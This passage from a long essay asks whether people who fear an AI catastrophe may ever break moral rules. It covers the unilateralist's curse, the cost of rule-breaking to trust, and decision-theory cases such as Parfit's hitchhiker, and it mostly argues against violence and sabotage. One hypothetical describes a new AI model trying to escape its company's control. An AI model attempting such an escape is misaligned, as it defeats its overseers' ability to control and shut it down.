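Self-distrust can protect a bad rule as easily as a good one. For example, a sect may forbid its members to question their leader. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments on *Ethical Injunctions*. Another reader commented that most religious people already react to arguments against their faith with something very like the automatic shutdown Yudkowsky wanted for an AI.

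One commenter suggested studying history to learn which rules led to good results, but his own example shows how hard that is. Socrates died for his principles and his ideas spread. Aristotle fled Athens so that the city wouldn't "sin twice against philosophy", but died a year later without achieving anything else notable.

There is a better reason to treat a ban on murder differently from a ban on questioning the leader. People who obey the ban on murder can still discuss whether it is a good rule, collect cases where it did harm, and persuade others to change it. A ban on questioning the leader keeps people from finding out when he is wrong. A rule that forbids an act but allows argument about the act is therefore safer to protect.

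Distrusting your own judgment also isn't a reason to obey someone else. A leader has the same kind of mind as his followers, and he has more power, which can corrupt his judgment. If a follower has good reason to doubt his own conclusion that somebody must die for the cause, he has at least as much reason to doubt a leader who tells him so. It is dangerous for people to distrust only themselves and hand the decision to somebody who has no such doubts.

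### The temptation to do nothing

Keeping the rules can also be self-serving. Someone who decides that breaking into a laboratory's computers would be wrong also avoids the risk of prison, and may be relieved to have a moral reason not to act. A commenter on *Ethical Injunctions* recalled a project manager who thought the German people should have stood up to Hitler. She wasn't willing to tell her own boss that her project was late, even though she risked only a smaller bonus.

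Another commenter, Tom McCabe, described a case in which self-interest weighs heavily against breaking the rule. He said he would have set off a bomb in Hitler's car in 1942, even if Hitler had been surrounded by babies. Since the SS might well have tortured him to death for it, he couldn't see how selfishness could have corrupted his judgement.

McCabe is right that if people rarely talk themselves into acts that will ruin them, someone who reaches such a conclusion is more likely to be right. In the invented example, cutting the rate of mistaken conclusions from 5% to 0.5% raises the chance of being right from 1.8% to 15%. But a would-be assassin may also want to be a hero or impress his friends, and these are benefits even if he dies. Even a completely unselfish person can be wrong about the facts. One reader replied that McCabe had assumed killing Hitler would stop the war or the murder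 of the Jews. Another compared McCabe with someone who would kill innocent Americans to end American imperialism, and said such attacks tend to make it worse.

Yudkowsky accepts that his rules will sometimes lead people to miss a chance to do good. His example in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* is a person who refuses to steal a loaf of bread that would have benefited them more than it cost the merchant. That is a small loss to accept for a rule that is right most of the time. If the missed chance were the survival of humanity, the loss would be enormous, and the argument would depend on whether breaking the rules by mistake also endangers survival.

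Someone who fears AI can still act without breaking moral rules. He can resign from a well-paid job or spend years campaigning, and both demand far more sacrifice than keeping a clear conscience. If he does neither, it is more likely because he wants to stay comfortable than because he is acting on principle.

### The unilateralist's curse

Another problem arises when any member of a group could take an action alone. The member who most overrates the action then decides for everyone, even if no one in the group is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

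Suppose 100 people could each carry out some harmful act, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all 100 judge correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that somebody acts. The risk can be just as high in a larger group whose members are far more reliable. With 10,000 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the mistake, it is also 63%. Thousands of people are now frightened of AI, so even if almost all of them are sensible, somebody might still do something terrible.

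In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If an action is moderately harmful (its true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero), a single person has a 16% chance of thinking it is good. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. Good actions don't pose a matching problem, because someone will nearly always recognise them.

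The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse at auctions. Bidders' guesses about the value of an oil field may be right on average, but the highest bidder wins and has probably guessed too high. Likewise, a person who finds that he alone is willing to break a rule should suspect that he has made the largest error.

This may have happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody because he thought it a threat to mankind, and other scientists may well have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know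 whether Rotblat did more harm than good. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did more harm than good when he released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm".

### Consulting, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the curse. They suggest several ways to follow it.

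The most obvious safeguard is to share information and reasoning with the others before anyone acts. Using the same invented figures as before, someone who concludes that a line must be crossed has a 1.8% chance of being right. If a second person independently disagrees, the chance falls to 0.2%. If the second person independently agrees, it rises to 24%, and if a third does too, it reaches 85%. Consultation is therefore very valuable, but only when the judgements are independent. Three friends who have read the same essays and talked to each other for years provide much less evidence than three strangers. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, makes the same point about a majority who all take their opinion from one guru.

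Consultation has other limits. People may not know who else is in their position, and they often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sometimes the discussion itself is dangerous, as when the question is whether to reveal how to make a weapon. Consultation works even less well for crimes, because someone planning a murder can safely discuss it only with people who are likely to approve.

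People who can't consult anyone can instead lower their estimate of how good the act would be, as sensible bidders do at auctions. They assume that their estimate is the most optimistic in the group and adjust for that. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which actions are as likely to be good as bad, and errors are typically as large as the real differences in value. A person alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.0. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, and they would usually need to know how many others are considering the same act.

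The remaining approach, summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to let the group decide what its members do without asking anyone to change their mind. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, because the decision would no longer fall to the most optimistic. More realistically, people can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference could agree on safety rules the following year.

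Laws don't always solve the problem. If each country makes its own, the most optimistic country decides for the world. Laws may also be biased. If the decision is put to a vote instead, it isn't clear who should take part. If only people who are able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the act so bad that they never learned how to do it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions often manage the curse without anyone reasoning about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Individual judgement matters more where society has no such protection. Armstrong gives rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies as examples, and says future AI falls into all three categories.

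The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to saboteurs. An activist could fairly complain that the developer who worries least goes ahead and everyone else bears the risk. But this doesn't justify sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues apply the curse equally to people who can each spoil a project on their own, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. They also warn that people may waste effort repeatedly undoing each other's work. Both the developer and the saboteur therefore have a reason to submit to a decision that neither controls.

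### Did lone rule-breakers do good in the past?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support them, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers, he would presumably have kept quiet.

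*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, listing beneficial unilateralists such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent and people tend to go along with the group, so a general principle of conformity would add to a pressure that is too strong. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of an action instead.

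Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that even if the curse did good overall in the past by offsetting too much deference, it could still be dangerous wherever that deference has weakened, as they suspect it has in science.

The heroic examples are also a poor guide to the gravest acts, because they support dissent and rescue much better than assassination. Schindler and Tubman broke laws and deceived people to rescue victims from those who were harming them, while Petrov declined to raise an alarm. None of them is famous for killing an innocent person because they had calculated that it was for the best.

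It also matters whose agreement a would-be unilateralist seeks. A commenter on the essay objected that Ellsberg's colleagues were not neutral judges of the common good, because most of them had taken part in what the papers revealed. An AI company employee who is considering a leak faces the same problem. If she imagines a vote among her colleagues, many of the voters will own shares in the company, and the public might vote the other way. The choice of group hardly matters for someone considering murder, because almost any group would say no.

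## Does willingness to break rules cost you your allies?

Suppose someone could judge perfectly when a moral rule had to be broken. Other people would have to decide whether to work with him with no way of knowing that his judgment was perfect. According to the trust argument, many would refuse, and he would lose more from their refusal than he could gain by breaking rules at the right moments.

The argument starts from the claim that no one can prevent an AI catastrophe alone. A safety researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a model needs her managers to believe her, and a company that slows down needs its rivals to slow down too. People cooperate only if they can predict what their partners will do, especially when keeping an agreement goes against their partners' interests. They judge this early, from what a partner has said and done and who his associates are. If they decide that he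 would deceive them for a good enough cause, they tell him less and leave him out of their plans, even if he hasn't yet deceived anyone.

Cooperation doesn't always require trust. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons although they hated each other, because neither government expected to benefit from a nuclear war. Inspectors can also check some promises, such as a promise not to build a data centre, but they can't check whether a researcher is exaggerating her fears or whether a colleague will still be keeping a secret next year. The argument that willingness to break rules loses you allies is much stronger in cases like these.

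Some evidence suggests that people can tell in advance who will betray them. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let students talk in groups of three for half an hour before each privately decided whether to cooperate with the others or betray them for money. About a quarter of the choices were betrayals. When a student had predicted that a partner would betray, the partner did so 57% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but students still suspected many partners who went on to cooperate.

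### "Relatively safe" to be around

Yudkowsky makes a version of the trust argument in a post of 1 April 2022, in which he wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to control AI and should try to "die with dignity". He used "dignity" to mean anything that improves the odds of survival, however slightly. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, only the title and the last answer were jokes, according to a colleague whose explanation Yudkowsky endorsed.

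An imaginary reader in the post proposes lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people were liars, their words would carry no information, and they couldn't coordinate with others or even among themselves. He thinks any real chance of survival will come as a surprise. For example, somebody might discover a method of controlling AI that works, and many people would have to act on it quickly. He asks why anyone should believe the people announcing the discovery if they had spent years deceiving everyone else.

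He then offers himself as an example of someone who is "relatively safe" to be near while the world is ending. He says he won't do anything extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world in real ...". He also says he knows that no such act exists, given how these things turn out.

This is closer to a forecast than a vow, because it depends on his opinion that no terrible act would save the world, and he could change that opinion. He asks readers not to take the post as a promise to play nice. He says only that he mostly expects to, since he foresees no options that would make it worth doing otherwise.

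Yudkowsky's assurance is worth more than its wording suggests because he is so pessimistic about clever plans. He writes that in an untested field like this one, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has no chance in practice, and even a plan he felt sure of might have a 50% chance. Someone who thinks this way would need overwhelming evidence before concluding that a murder would save the world. But a more optimistic person could give the same assurance and be far more dangerous. When the imaginary reader remarks that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them whatever he knows.

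The "unless" clause also makes Yudkowsky least predictable if a real chance of survival appears, which is when his allies would need to rely on one another more than before. His statement that "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure" reassures them only while the situation looks hopeless. Once there was a real chance, an unethical shortcut might look for the first time as though it could succeed. An ally who shares his view that such shortcuts never work has little to fear. Anyone else would prefer the flat prohibition he proposed in 2008 on murdering innocent people who have helped you.

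On the other hand, he is at least open about the exception. Many people who say they would never do something terrible have exceptions of their own that they haven't mentioned or noticed.

### How reliable must an ally be?

The more an ally stands to lose by trusting you, the more reliable she should require you to be. Suppose she gains 1 if you keep faith with her and loses 9 if you betray her. If the probability of betrayal is *q*, she expects to gain (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 10%. She expects to gain 0.5 if *q* is 5% and to lose 0.5 if it is 15%. If she would lose 99, perhaps because she is handing over a secret that could end her career, she should trust you only if the probability of betrayal is below 1%.

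Most people betray a partner only in an emergency, and most of them pass this test because emergencies are rare. If one in fifty dealings involves an emergency, someone who always betrays his partner in emergencies does so 2% of the time. But a person who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may see the whole period as an emergency. Suppose he betrays a partner whenever it would help his cause, which is in a fifth of his dealings. His allies then face a 20% chance of betrayal and lose an average of 1 each time they trust him. They should therefore avoid him, even though he can truthfully say that he betrays people only in emergencies.

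The same calculation shows how a few unreliable people can hurt a whole group. Imagine a movement of 100 people, of whom 88 would never betray an outsider and 12 would do so for the cause. An outsider who can't tell them apart faces a 12% chance of betrayal, so she refuses to ally with any of them, including the 88 she could have trusted.

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Considering Considerateness*, apply this kind of reasoning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They argue that being friendly or reliable usually has only small direct benefits but can do a lot of good indirectly, by improving a person's reputation and making a community more cooperative. These indirect benefits are greater in a community that does important work, because each member's conduct affects how well the others can work together and what outsiders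 think of them all. They conclude that altruists should be unusually considerate. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 illustrated the risk to a shared reputation. Effective altruists who had never worked there had to answer for its founder, one of their largest donors.

Schubert and his co-authors also accept that considerateness has downsides and that people sometimes shouldn't be considerate. Their argument gives people, especially members of a group, more reason not to break trust, but it doesn't show that they never should. The argument also doesn't depend on a particular fear about the future. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* reaches a similar conclusion for people whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering.

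### Acting as if everyone will know

A consequentialist who accepts all this still needs a way to decide when to keep a particular promise. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) proposes choosing the act with the best consequences, while pretending that choosing any given option would make everyone know that you are the kind of person who chooses it.

Suppose an employee of an AI company tells an activist in confidence about a failed safety test. The activist can do 30 units of good by using the information quietly, and publishing it would do another 10. By ordinary consequentialist reasoning, he should publish, since 40 is more than 30. Under Christiano's rule, he has to imagine that the employee knew beforehand that he would publish. She then wouldn't have told him anything, and he would have done no good. He therefore compares 30 with zero and keeps the secret.

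This looks strange because she has already told him, and nothing he does now can change that. Christiano replies that her opinion of him was based on his past conduct, the conduct of people like him, his reputation, her reasoning about what he would do, and her reading of his character. He thinks each of these gives the activist some reason to be trustworthy. If the activist publishes, for instance, he and activists like him will find it harder to get secrets in future. Christiano argues that since these sources together account for everything she expected of him, pretending she could foresee his choice gives roughly the same answer as adding up the separate reasons. Some of the reasons, he acknowledges, require an unusual theory of rational choice, so someone who doubts that theory would get a weaker result.

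The rule doesn't require Christiano to keep every promise or always tell the truth. He says he would probably lie if someone asked him a question and even refusing to answer would give away a secret. He gives his promises weight but doesn't treat them as unbreakable. In his experience, the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any, and somebody bound only by the literal wording of his promises is barely a better ally than somebody with no scruples. For example, such a person might promise not to publish your secret and then read it aloud at a meeting.

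A commenter objected that people will trust you only if you follow the ordinary standards of integrity, whatever your own theory says. For example, friends tell each other "I'll be there for you whatever happens", although almost nobody would protect a friend who turned out to be a serial killer. Somebody who spelt out the exceptions would seem odd and lose trust. Christiano answered that the ordinary assurance is straightforward if you mean what your friend will understand by it. This is a good answer for friendship, where both people know roughly what the exceptions are. It works less well for someone whose private exceptions include preventing the end of the world, since his friends may not know that he thinks the exception already applies.

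Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay, but he had become more sympathetic to moral intuitions that don't rest on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify them all by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning.

His change of mind bears on how far allies can trust someone who values integrity only for its results. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay from August 2022, observes that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. This is reasonable, because someone who values integrity only for its results might later find an argument that it has bad results in a particular case. The essay suggests that consequentialists could come to value integrity for its own sake, which would give allies less reason to worry that a new argument would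 change their behavior.

### Do people trust those who refuse to sacrifice others?

Psychologists have tested part of the trust argument with versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by killing one. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) ran a series of experiments in which more than 2,400 participants judged people who either accepted or rejected such a sacrifice. Participants rated those who rejected it as more moral and more trustworthy. They also entrusted them with more money in a game where the recipient could return some of it or keep it all, and were more confident of getting money back.

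Participants seem to have cared about more than whether someone obeyed a rule. They had more trust in someone who chose the sacrifice if he had found the decision difficult. In a version where the potential victim had said whether he wanted to live or die, participants preferred the person who respected his wishes, even if that meant killing him.

A later experiment by Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested trust in leaders during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. The dilemmas concerned public policy, such as whether doctors should take ventilators from older patients to give them to younger ones. Participants either rated their trust in a leader or voted for one to handle a charitable donation, knowing that the leader could steal some of the money. On both measures, leaders who endorsed harming some people to save a greater number lost trust. But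 leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, for example by sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good, earned more trust than those who put their own country first. This suggests that people who fear extinction can care impartially about all of humanity without losing trust, and that distrust begins when they are willing to sacrifice somebody.

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2021) found evidence that predictability helps explain this reaction, as the trust argument assumes. In six studies with 1,988 Americans and 81 Dani people in Papua, participants saw people who would sacrifice one person for the greater good as less predictable and less moral than those who refused. When the researchers made the willingness to sacrifice seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred those who refused.

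Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. Bostyn and Roets (2017), who had designed two similar studies without knowing about Everett's, broadly confirmed it. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) then tried a wider range of dilemmas and found that the result depended mainly on the participants' own morals, because participants trusted people who would make the same choice as them about whether to sacrifice one person.

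This weakens the trust argument within a group of committed consequentialists, who may like and trust each other partly because they would all break the same rules. It weakens the argument less for outsiders, because a campaign for an AI treaty has to persuade officials and voters, many of whom would refuse the sacrifice. The experiments also measure first impressions of strangers, mostly based on a single opinion and with small sums at stake. They don't show how much a long record of honest dealing would offset an alarming answer to a trolley problem.

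### When there may be no tomorrow

Reputation matters because people will have to deal with each other again. The endgame objection is that someone who expects the world to end soon has little reason to protect his reputation. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners each choose in every round whether to cooperate or betray. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

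Suppose that each partner cooperates until the other betrays him, and never cooperates with him again after that. If *p* is the chance of another round, steady cooperation is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) in total. Betraying now is worth 5, plus 1 in each later round, or 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well only when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.5

At an 80% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 15 and betrayal 9. At 30%, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and betrayal about 5.4.

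Cooperation is even harder to sustain if both partners know which round is last. In a game of ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because a betrayal can't be punished afterwards. Both can therefore expect betrayal in the tenth round whatever they do in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two people who agreed on when the world would end could therefore lose their reason to trust each other long before then.

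High stakes strengthen the objection. A betrayal that could save the world would have a payoff far above 5. If the payoff were 1,000 and the other figures stayed the same, cooperation would require a 99.8% chance of another round. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dignity post took this attitude, saying that "a cornered rat should always fight" and that people should break moral rules to improve humanity's odds by about one in 100,000. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. He advised against injuring the reputations of people who were still gathering resources and watching for a positive surprise. His reply works against rule-breaking that would achieve almost nothing, but it is less convincing against someone who believes he has found the one betrayal that would succeed.

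How soon would the end have to be for the ordinary version of the objection to work? Someone who gives humanity only a 50% chance of surviving the next year, and who deals with his allies every month, should still expect about a 94% chance of reaching the next month. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, that is easily enough for cooperation. He would have to think that extinction within the month was more likely than not before his fear of it gave him a selfish reason to cheat. (Partnerships also end for duller reasons, such as people changing jobs.)

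The reasoning from a known last round also fails when nobody knows which round is last. In experiments by Dal Bó (2005), students cooperated more when another round was more likely. They also cooperated more in games that might stop after any round than in fixed-length games with the same average number of rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed mathematically that even when the last round is known, selfish players can cooperate through most of a long game if each thinks there is a small chance that the other always repays cooperation.

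The payoff of 1,000 is harder to answer. If the future of humanity is at stake, keeping an alliance together may also help to save it, so the rewards of cooperation should rise too. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the required chance of another round at 50%. The objection therefore works only if some betrayal would save the world when continued cooperation would not. Yudkowsky denies that such acts exist, so anyone who makes the objection has to claim both that they do and that he can recognise one.

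*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky from the same month, shows how hard it would be to recognise one. It recommends thinking like a losing card player who plans for the few draws that could still win the game, but it rejects crazy or violent plans as unlikely to work. A commenter objected that a card player knows which cards are left, whereas people facing AI don't know all the ways they might still survive. Someone who thinks he has found the only way to survive may destroy others he never noticed, including some that depend on people trusting each other.

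Another reply is that allies may detect a planned betrayal in advance. Suppose there are ten rounds and everyone knows it. A person who would keep faith even in the last round can find a partner of the same kind and earn 30. A schemer who plans to betray such a partner in the last round earns 32 if she doesn't suspect him. If she sees through him at the start and they never cooperate, he earns 10. He does better by scheming only if his chance of being found out is below one in eleven. Reliability can therefore be the better disposition even if allies aren't brilliant judges of character. This gives the schemer a reason to become trustworthy before the game starts, but it is less clear what reason he has to keep faith in the tenth round.

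### Is trust most valuable in a crisis?

Many people who reject violence over AI would say that people most need to trust each other when the world is ending. In a 2026 comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the Less Wrong writer Raemon suggested this as the structural reason ordinary ideas of goodness still apply in extreme situations, but said he wasn't confident it was true. He thought Yudkowsky might have good grounds for believing it, and wished somebody would write out the whole argument, saying which parts were solid and which were still unclear.

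In a crisis, people have less time to check what others tell them, and mistakes do more harm. If a researcher tells her company on a Friday night that its newest model is trying to escape, the managers can't wait for an independent study. They will shut it down only if they believe her, and they are less likely to believe her if she has exaggerated before. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity* wrote that people facing doom look for extreme strategies that "burn the coordination commons" without really solving the problem. He was comparing trust to shared land that one reckless user can ruin for everyone, though he admitted he was a bit confused about whether his claim was right.

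It is hard to show that trust matters more than anything a betrayal could achieve, because some crises may depend on one person's action and leave no time for anyone else to help. If an engineer can stop a dangerous model by lying to her manager, what her manager thinks of her afterward may not matter much. The general claim that crises make trust valuable doesn't settle her case, because it doesn't establish how often such cases arise or how often people wrongly think they are in one.

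Raemon also noticed that the way people argue can make others trust them less. Members of the public become uneasy when somebody explains at length why terrorism wouldn't work instead of saying that it is wrong. As far as listeners can tell, a person who has stepped outside familiar moral rules and uses unfamiliar words might do anything. They would have to follow the whole argument to find out, and might still suspect a trick. Yudkowsky's way of reassuring people, by explaining at length why no unethical act would succeed, is especially likely to make them uneasy.

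### What if nobody finds out?

If allies react only to what they know, breaking a rule in secret might seem to lose you no allies. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* discusses the standard example of a doctor who kills one patient and uses her organs to save two others. Utilitarians usually reply that this would destroy trust in medicine and so do far more harm than good. But if nobody ever learned of the killing, patients would go on trusting their doctors.

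Christiano answers that a low chance of discovery is less of an advantage than it appears. Suppose Bob might cheat Alice, and she has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing. To deter him equally in both cases, she has to react ten times as strongly when the chance is 5%. A penalty of 10 at a 50% chance and a penalty of 100 at a 5% chance both have an expected value of 5. She also catches hard-to-notice cheating less often, so each discovery tells her more about people like Bob. And people tend to think that what someone does when he probably won't get caught reveals his real character.

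A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of discovery only up to a point, because a person can lose no more than his whole reputation. If the chance were one in a million, the penalty would have to be 500,000 times larger than at 50% to deter him equally. Christiano grants that a truly undetectable act by a stranger is a special case, but he thinks people's reasons to behave well return quickly once others have some way to find out or guess.

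Serious crimes are rarely so well hidden, because they usually need accomplices. If five people know about a plan and each has a 5% chance of talking in any year, the secret has only a 60% chance of lasting two years and about an 8% chance of lasting ten. From the first day, the accomplices also know that their leader will deceive people for the cause, and they have to wonder whether he is deceiving them.

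A lie that one person tells alone is the harder case. An ally might ask him, "Would you lie to me if you were certain I'd never find out?" If he says yes, she will stop trusting him, and if he says no without meaning it, he has already lied to her. To answer no honestly, he has to be someone who wouldn't tell such a lie, even though it may never be in his interest to hold back.

### Allies who want someone ruthless

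Some allies prefer a partner who will do whatever is necessary. They may see a willingness to break rules as proof that he takes the danger seriously, and worry that a more scrupulous person would hesitate when it mattered. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested that the attacker might have meant to signal the strength of his conviction. The commenter added that other people could take the attack as a sign that he, and everyone else who warns about extinction, was violently insane.

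Following rules too rigidly can also make someone harder to trust. If you were hiding from a murderous government, you wouldn't want to stay with someone who refused to lie to the police. You could trust a host who would lie for you because you would know whom he was willing to deceive and why. You need him to protect you when it becomes dangerous, and an absolute rule against lying would make him less dependable. The argument that breaking rules costs you trust is therefore weak when the people relying on you expect the rule-breaking and would approve of it.

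The objection that rule-breaking drives away allies is much stronger against someone who breaks rules whenever his own estimate of the greater good tells him to. An ally may enjoy having him deceive her opponents, but if he thinks that saving eight billion lives justifies lying to a senator, he could use the same reason to lie to her as soon as she became an obstacle. The researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar complaint about AI developers who plan to save the world by forcing all their rivals to stop, since the rivals can see that the plan is aimed at them.

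Ruthless partners can still be useful when interests coincide. Britain and the United States fought alongside Stalin from 1941, although he had made a pact with Hitler in 1939, because they needed his army and could see that he had strong reasons to fight. But they hid the atomic bomb project from him, though his spies told him about it. A movement with a reputation for ruthlessness might likewise find partners for a single campaign, but nobody at the AI companies would give it the information it needed.

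## Can it be rational to keep a rule when breaking it looks better?

Suppose someone has corrected for all her biases and is right that breaking a rule would do more good this time. Nobody will ever find out, so she won't lose any allies. In *Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky argues that it may still be rational for her to keep the rule, since her chance to break it may exist only because somebody expected her to keep it.

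### The priest and the murderer

Yudkowsky's example is a serial killer who tells a Catholic priest that he has murdered six people and plans to murder more. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should not go to the police, because the killer would never have come if priests broke the seal of confession. Since he did come, the priest can try to talk him out of killing again. The killer stays away from psychiatrists because he knows that one might break a confidence "just this once".

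Some evidence suggests that confidentiality works this way. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take steps to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many other states later adopted similar rules. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted them at different times and found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stayed away from therapy, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This is only one study, and the states may have differed in other ways.

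Yudkowsky then imagines a man telling a "rationalist Confessor", a secular version of a priest, that he will wipe out humanity tomorrow with something he has made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky doesn't think it is obvious that the confessor should report him.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a man with such a plan has a 30% chance of confiding in a confessor who would keep his secret, and that she would talk him out of it half the time. A policy of silence then prevents 15% of these plots. If he expects her to report him, he has only a 5% chance of coming. When he does come and she reports him, the police stop him 90% of the time, so a policy of reporting prevents 4.5%. But once he has confided in her, persuasion has a 50% chance of stopping him and calling the police has a 90% chance. Reporting him then looks much better, although he probably wouldn't have come to a confessor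 who would report him.

MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion as *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, and one commenter argued that Yudkowsky's position was less strange than it sounded, because he would break his word to save the world, but in this case keeping his word gives him the best chance of saving the world. Another said that he was choosing to have the opportunity at all.

The same reasoning can also favour reporting. If the man had a 20% chance of coming even when he expected the confessor to report him, reporting would prevent 18% of plots, while silence would still prevent only 15%. She might also do better by announcing one exception, for plots to kill everyone, so that ordinary murderers could still confess in confidence. The argument supports whatever policy works best when people know about it, and Yudkowsky doesn't show that this is always a policy without exceptions.

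### Parfit's hitchhiker

Philosophers study the same problem in a case named after Derek Parfit, who devised an early version. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes someone dying in the desert. A driver offers him a lift to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. He values his life at $1,000,000 and cares only about himself.

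He would gladly pay $1,000 to live. But he knows that once he is in the city, he will be safe whether or not he pays, so he will have no reason to pay and won't. If he says that he will, he is lying, and the driver will almost certainly notice and leave him to die. Somebody who really would pay can say so honestly and survive.

On average, a person who would pay loses $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), and a person who wouldn't loses $990,000. With these values, being someone who would pay is better as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* also points out that the driver doesn't need to be an exceptional judge of character.

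Decision theories disagree about whether he should pay once he is in the city, but causal and evidential decision theory both imply that he should keep the money. Under causal decision theory, people should compare what each act would cause, and paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had done. He already knows he is safe, so learning that he had paid would only be bad news.

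Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the hitchhiker should pay. He should choose the result of his reasoning that would have the best consequences, wherever that reasoning has an effect. The driver predicted how he would reason in the city and acted on her prediction. As the LessWrong wiki's *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* explains, he made the same prediction himself in the desert, and could truthfully say yes only if his later reasoning would end in payment. He should also pay under updateless decision theory, a close relative developed on Less Wrong, because he should follow the policy that would have looked best before he knew how things would turn out. The philosopher Schwarz places functional decision theory in a wider family of theories that judge an act by whether people who do well are disposed to perform it.

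Causal decision theorists reply that the driver is merely rewarding people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards anyone who will predictably pay, however they reason, and that anyone is able to pay. They add that a causal decision theorist in the desert would welcome a device that forced him to pay later. If it is rational to bind yourself, they argue, it is rational to act as if you had. But some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to bind himself in the desert and still refuse to pay in the city.

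Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge a gap in functional decision theory. Using the theory requires imagining that a fixed calculation had a different result, which is like imagining that 2 + 2 made 5, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

The feeling that the hitchhiker should pay may have little to do with decision theory. Suppose you see two glass boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second only because she expected you to leave the first behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as the hitchhiker's choice, yet most philosophers would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may judge the two cases differently partly because a hitchhiker who refused to pay would be betraying someone who had saved his life. If so, many people would pay the driver because they owe her the money,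 which they can know without a new decision theory.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

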